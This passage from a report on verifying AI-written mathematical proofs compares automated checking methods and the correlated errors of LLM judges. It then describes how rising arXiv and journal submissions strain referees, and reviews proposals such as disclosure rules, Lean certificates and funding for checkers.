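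Another weakness of Putnam100 is that its correct solutions are official ones, while language models wrote all the wrong ones, so a checker could do well partly by responding to the style. Language models wrote all the solutions in Hard2Verify, where OSVerify improved on voting by less than three points with GPT-5 mini, but by more than 15 with gpt-oss-120b. Training the validator helped a great deal on Putnam100 but not at all on Hard2Verify. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement on Hard2Verify to the proposer, which had already found about as many of the errors as it could.

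### Rejecting on any objection, and checking in blocks

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, use a simpler rule and reject a proof if any of several checks finds an error. Their best version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops at the first error. On 1,000 graded olympiad proofs, this raised GPT-5 mini's catch rate from about 66% to 82%, while false alarms rose from about 8% to 15%. Majority voting made almost no difference.

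Some of those false alarms pointed to real errors. The researchers examined 20 from GPT-5 mini and found that ten concerned critical errors the human graders had missed, six concerned minor errors and four were groundless. For a much weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were groundless. Published false alarm rates may therefore be too high for strong checkers, though not for weak ones.

The pessimistic rule does badly under a strict limit on false alarms, because every extra check is another chance to reject a correct proof. Nie and colleagues tested it with 16 checks and at most 5% false alarms. It caught no flawed proofs on Putnam100 or FirstProof-Eval with either model. On Hard2Verify, it matched voting when the model was GPT-5 mini and caught about 2% of flawed proofs when it was gpt-oss-120b. OSVerify also rejects a proof over a single error, but only after the validator has confirmed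 that error repeatedly.

Barkallah and colleagues introduced pseudo-formalization, in which a model first rewrites the proof as a set of blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each block separately, assuming the conclusions of any other blocks it uses are correct. The last step is to decide which of the reported errors are serious enough to count.

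In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma took this to mean that all the nonzero elements have the same sign, which is false for a set such as {1, −2}. The checker found the mismatch when the early result was written out as a premise next to the lemma. Many invented lemmas overstate an earlier result in this way.

Pseudo-formalization with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors that referees had identified in machine proofs from First Proof's June round, compared with 54% for a plain judge. About three quarters of each method's objections matched a referee's. The test had only 24 errors, so the difference is about three errors, and it had too few correct proofs (three) to measure a false alarm rate. Both methods were also run with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini on 100 arXiv papers containing errors that their authors later corrected, and both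 missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

The model can also silently repair a gap or change a claim while rewriting a proof, in which case the checker judges a different proof from the original. The researchers added an optional step that compares the rewrite with the original, and results got worse when they left it out.

The two approaches can be combined. When Nie and colleagues used their validator to judge the errors that pseudo-formalization had proposed on Hard2Verify, the catch rate reached 94.4% with at most 5% false alarms, compared with 89.6% with voting.

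### Why repeated checks are not independent

Suppose half of the wrong proofs contain errors that a model catches 80% of the time, and the other half contain errors that it never catches. One check catches 40% of the wrong proofs. Five checks catch nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so they miss about 50% of the wrong proofs. If each check had an independent 40% chance of catching any wrong proof, all five would miss 0.6^5, or about 8%, of them.

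Using different models as judges helps less when they tend to err on the same questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

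Other tests give similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. A model from another company therefore probably adds more than another run of the same model, but much less than an independent judge would.

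None of these three studies used proofs, and Kohli's treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer for sentences that are often ambiguous, so the exact numbers may not carry over to proofs. Shared blind spots do occur with proofs, though. All seven judges missed the circular argument about φ, and 12 rounds of AI checks missed the error in the Manin constant draft that OSVerify later found.

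### What the referee still has to do

When a checker objects to a proof, the referee has to decide whether the error is real and whether it is fatal. In the First Proof test, about a quarter of the objections matched nothing the referees had reported, and ProofGrader's mistakes show that AI graders can judge an error to be more or less serious than it is. Examining an objection should usually take less time than reading the whole proof, because the objection comes with a location and a reason. But these studies did not measure how much expert time this saves.

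A checker's report of no errors is harder to interpret, because the referee has no passage to look up. Its reliability depends on how often the checker catches the kind of error the proof might contain. MathErrataBench contains only errors that people had already found, and even GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than the models in these tests, missed nearly a quarter of them.

If an AI checker finds no errors in a proof, the referee could start by looking for the kinds of errors that AI judges have missed, such as a conclusion used as a premise, an assumption that the theorem doesn't include, or a central claim with a polished argument around it but no proof. A Lean certificate would spare the referee this search, but the referee would still have to read its formal statement.

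## What checking costs referees, journals and preprint servers

Even with a good AI checker, somebody has to examine its objections and decide whether to accept the proof. The evidence about the current workload consists of a few counts, some first-hand accounts and many forecasts. The best counts come from arXiv, whose volunteer moderators screen submissions but don't referee them. These counts measure how many papers arrive, but not how hard each one is to check.

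### Measured: submissions to arXiv

| Month | All fields | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2016 | 9,869 | – |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | – |
| January 2026 | – | 4,040 |
| August 2026 | – | 6,307 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | – |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | – |

The September totals are from Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's own announcement of a new limit on submissions. The October total is from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), and the mathematics figures are from Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*

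Submissions to arXiv grew by about 10% a year between 2016 and 2024, then by about 40% a year over the next two years. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received around 24,700 submissions in September 2026. It received 40,363, more than 15,000 above that figure.

Boboris thinks AI tools are helping to drive the increase by making parts of research faster and easier. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, notes that submissions to arXiv's category for AI research grew more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026, while the other categories roughly doubled. The growth in the other categories is better evidence that the tools are speeding up the writing of papers. The AI category might have grown quickly without them, because more people now study AI.

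The number of mathematics papers rose by 56% in seven months, although part of the rise could be seasonal, because this compares a January with an August. If all 2,267 extra papers went to journals and one referee spent the usual eight to ten hours on each, refereeing them would take 18,000 to 23,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for more than 100 people. The real figure must be lower, because some papers never go to a journal and editors reject others without sending them to a referee.

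This estimate assumes that no paper has become harder to check. If a third of the August papers were machine-written and took 50% longer to referee than the rest, the average time per paper would rise by 17%, and the total load by 82% instead of 56%. Most of the increase would still come from the number of papers.

The September submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators, about one for every four or five papers. Without a 2024 figure for comparison, it is unclear whether each paper now takes them more work.

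### The limit of two papers a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter, in every field, to two submissions per calendar month. Boboris explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators only had to restrain people well above it. That limit is no longer clear. The rule is a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its moderation tools.

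A rejected paper counts towards the two, because moderators have already spent time on it. 闻乐 adds that arXiv has kept a rule from 2024 that nobody may have more than three active submissions at once. According to the same article, arXiv complained of "thin" papers with little content and "salami" papers made by slicing one piece of research into several. When someone divides one study into four papers, moderators have four submissions to process and journals may have to find four referees, even though the papers aren't necessarily hard to check and each may even be easier to read.

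In the first month of the limit, submissions rose by another 4% to a record. The limit didn't reverse the trend, though the total might have been higher without it. One reason may be that the limit affects only people who submit a lot. If 100 people submit one paper each and five submit eight each, the total is 140, and the limit cuts it to 110. Thirty new authors with one paper each would bring it back to 140.

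The limit also applies only to the person who submits the paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the rule bases the amount of science that can enter the record each month on how much time arXiv's volunteer moderators have, not on how much science people are doing. That is a fair description, and a mathematician with three good results in a month does have to wait. But if the moderators' time is fixed, the alternative is a queue or less careful screening.

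Preprint servers have tried other restrictions. Cohen (2026), the director of the social science server SocArXiv, reports that it stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators. Cole (2026) reported for 404 Media in May 2026 that arXiv would ban researchers for a year if they submitted "AI slop". Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) reports doubts that arXiv's staff can enforce such rules at scale. Enforcement is difficult in mathematics because, unless a proof is obviously nonsense, somebody has to read it closely to establish that it is.

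### Reported: journals, referees and single proofs

Comparable figures for mathematics journals are scarce. The most useful would be monthly submissions, the share that editors reject without refereeing, the number of people an editor must ask before one agrees to referee, and the hours each report takes. These figures could help distinguish the burden of more papers from the burden of papers that are harder to check. More papers should lead referees to refuse more often, but the hours per report should stay the same for papers of a given length. Harder papers should increase those hours, even at a journal whose submissions are flat.

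The available evidence is testimony, mostly about volume. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that journal editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's Committee on Publishing, told the magazine that AI can be extremely useful, but that its usefulness is becoming small "compared to the huge mess around it". Outside mathematics, Lemire's *Writing a paper is no longer a signal* (2026) charts the manuscripts one journal editor receives each week and argues that a finished paper no longer shows that anyone made a great effort.

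Some proofs have no referee. Tao writes that websites that collect mathematical problems, such as the Erdős problems database, already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert has volunteered to check them, and several submitters have said they aren't qualified to do so. Counts of hours worked leave out the expert time these proofs still need.

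There is less testimony about how long it takes to check one machine-written proof, and the accounts conflict. Craven, a professor at the University of Birmingham, can now get a respectable 20-page paper on a minor problem at the press of a button. Craven could probably produce two such papers in a day and read them carefully enough to believe that any remaining errors were subtle. That is at most half a day per paper, less than a referee's report usually takes, and Craven's trust in machine-written and human mathematics is converging. But this estimate is for problems that Craven would choose, in a familiar field. Referees don't have that choice, and subtle errors are the ones they most need to find.

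Harder problems need more reading. The five Banach space proofs that Acuaviva and Acuaviva checked run to about 100 pages in edited form. The two researchers kept to a single field because only someone who knows the definitions and the local literature can do this checking. Only a small part of the profession can therefore share the work, even if mathematics as a whole has plenty of referees.

Justin Solomon, an associate dean of engineering at MIT, said on a podcast that he had given up on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations within the first few pages, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026). This shows that one highly educated reader found the proof hard to read, but it is weak evidence of how long a specialist would need, because he would give up just as fast on many proofs written by humans.

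### Predicted: more proofs than anyone can absorb

Tao, who forecasts "proof abundance", divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI speeds up the first stage most. Tao expects proofs to pile up faster than people can verify them, verified proofs to pile up faster than anyone can write them up readably, and even good papers to overwhelm volunteer referees. He also expects journals to publish more papers than the community can work into a definitive form.

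Tao assumes that AI can do a reasonable fraction of research-level tasks and asks what would follow. The assumption looks safe by now, but the size of the backlogs depends on how the stages change relative to each other. Suppose papers get no harder, and the experts in a field can referee 100 a month but receive 110. After a year 120 papers are waiting, and a new one waits just over a month. If they receive 156, the increase that Craven found in mathematics, 672 are waiting after a year, and a new paper waits almost seven months.

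Lean certificates would shorten the queue for verification but send more proofs on to the next stage. Tao expects that mathematicians may soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understands well enough to explain. In that case, readers would have more work left to do, and it would be harder, because they would have to find the idea of the proof, not just judge whether it is right.

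Craven predicts that January 2027 could see more than twice as many mathematics papers on arXiv as January 2026, and thinks that journals can't absorb even a 50% rise. One reason Craven gives is that mathematicians referee mainly because they want others to referee their own papers, and a language model that writes papers doesn't referee in return. Someone who submits four papers a year can do their share by writing four or five reports, which takes roughly 30 to 50 hours, but someone who submitted two papers a day would need to write two reports a day, which would take 16 to 20 hours.

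Refereeing work would also be divided unevenly. Craven expects editors to avoid people known for mass-producing papers with AI, whom they may not consider experts, and to ask mathematicians who write their own papers instead. Those mathematicians, who would have gained the least from the new tools, would get more requests and either accept too many or refuse more often.

Existing paper mills sell fake papers to scientists. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, warns that a new kind could mass-produce papers by training one program to generate important-looking questions and using another to try to answer them. Even at a 2% success rate, 10,000 questions would yield 200 papers. These papers might be correct, in which case a check for errors wouldn't stop them.

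Hahnel (2026), in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, accepts that repositories are under pressure but denies that this makes more publishing bad. Hahnel proposes showing clearly whether anyone has checked each contribution, and letting AI help authors check their work before they ask other people to. Referees' total workload depends on how many papers authors ask experts to judge, not on how many papers exist, and authors will keep asking while their careers depend on that judgment. Craven points out that funders and promotion committees treat a paper without a journal's approval as worthless.

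*Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?* (Goldman, 2026) concludes that mathematicians can do without journals. Ending them would remove most compulsory refereeing, but the checking would then fall to whoever wanted to use a theorem. Several people might each spend days on a proof that one referee could have rejected.

### Moving the cost back to authors

Most proposals try to make authors do more of the checking, or at least make the referee's part easier. The Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, contains 23 recommendations. Tao quotes several, including that authors should disclose the tools they used, give precise and complete references, and provide formal proofs where feasible. Precise references would address one of the most common complaints from First Proof's referees.

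In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should require detailed disclosure of AI use, and gives an example by listing the essay's own uses of GPT-5.6 Sol, such as finding examples and helping with the bibliography. Such a statement takes the author a few minutes to write. A referee can learn from it that polished writing is no sign of a careful author, and perhaps which parts a person has worked through, though the statement doesn't verify any of the work.

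The available evidence on the enforcement of disclosure rules is discouraging. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, describes being asked three times in two months to review papers that seemed largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals, none of them in mathematics, required disclosure. In each case the disclosure statement was missing or incomplete, and the editors declined to act when Munger raised it. These are only three papers, and Munger identified the AI writing by eye. But if disclosure makes referees more suspicious, it puts honest authors at a disadvantage and gives authors a reason to hide their use of AI. Tao thinks it is essential to avoid a situation in which people use AI covertly to escape criticism from colleagues.

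Checking a paper with AI before posting it takes authors more work, though still not much. On the Proofs and Prompts site, Gehrunger recommends it for new manuscripts and suggests that mathematicians run their older papers through a model too. The best evidence that it works is the fall in major errors that MathArena found in papers from August and September 2026, but that fall has other possible explanations. Even if the checks caused all of it, they may not have reduced the number of papers referees have to read, because an author who finds an error usually repairs it and submits anyway. If a proof can't be repaired, the check saves a referee a whole day.

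Some mathematicians would refuse to run the check. Commenters on Gehrunger's post objected to relying on AI companies whose treatment of society and the mathematical community they consider harmful. A journal that required the check would have to decide what to do about authors who refused, or run the check itself. Tao imagines journals using AI to screen for inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent exposition, much as they now screen for plagiarism, but he doesn't believe that human referees can be removed from the process.

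*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026), by a computer scientist, proposes that authors submit a 1,500-word brief and a machine-verifiable appendix of any length in place of the usual paper. Human reviewers would read the brief and judge whether the work is worthwhile, and models would check the rest. The mathematical equivalent might be a short account of the theorem and its main idea, with a Lean certificate behind it. This would sharply cut the reading for results that already have a certificate, but somebody would have to formalise the others. Lean also can't check whether the brief describes the proof accurately.

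Other proposals would give machine-written proofs a separate venue. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a public site of the same name where people can post such proofs, find gaps, suggest repairs and point out that a result is already known. Contributors would get visible credit for checking a proof or for turning 50 obscure pages into five clear ones. The site could also reduce duplicated effort by showing which problems people have already put to a model. It might relieve journals, but volunteers would have to do the checking. Trombetti has posted AI-written solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory, without checking every detail, partly to see whether others will. The unvouched proofs in the Erdős database suggest that often they won't, even though that database is free to read and its problems are well known. Credit might change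 this if hiring committees valued it.

Penalizing wrong submissions would put the risk on authors more directly. First Proof's penalty for wrong answers is a small test of this idea, and only one of five systems withheld any answers.

The remaining option is to pay the people who check proofs. On 15 October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) describes it as funding for evaluating AI-produced research. OpenAI is giving $5 million and access to its models, according to 新智元, and Anthropic's $5 million includes computing power and use of Claude. The foundation will spend the funds on workshops, conferences and similar activities, so the money isn't just for referees' fees.

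A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) calculated that OpenAI's $5 million comes to about $7,000 for each manuscript in its October release, enough to pay an expert for perhaps seven days at consultants' rates. That would be more than enough time for an ordinary paper, which takes a referee about one day, but it might not be enough for a 199-page paper.

The results were cheap to produce compared with checking them. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing, so one day of expert reading at $1,000 costs at least as much. The gap narrows if their estimate excludes failed attempts. About eleven problems were attempted for every released result, so if spending was equal on each problem, the computing cost per result would be $1,100 to $11,000.

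Specialists' time is probably a tighter limit than money. One report on each of the 722 manuscripts, at eight to ten hours apiece, would take roughly 6,000 to 7,000 hours, and at $1,000 a day the $5 million would cover that several times over. A company that wants twice as many proofs can rent more computers, but the few specialists who can referee a paper on, for example, the trilinear Hilbert transform have to take the hours from their own research, and training another specialist takes years.
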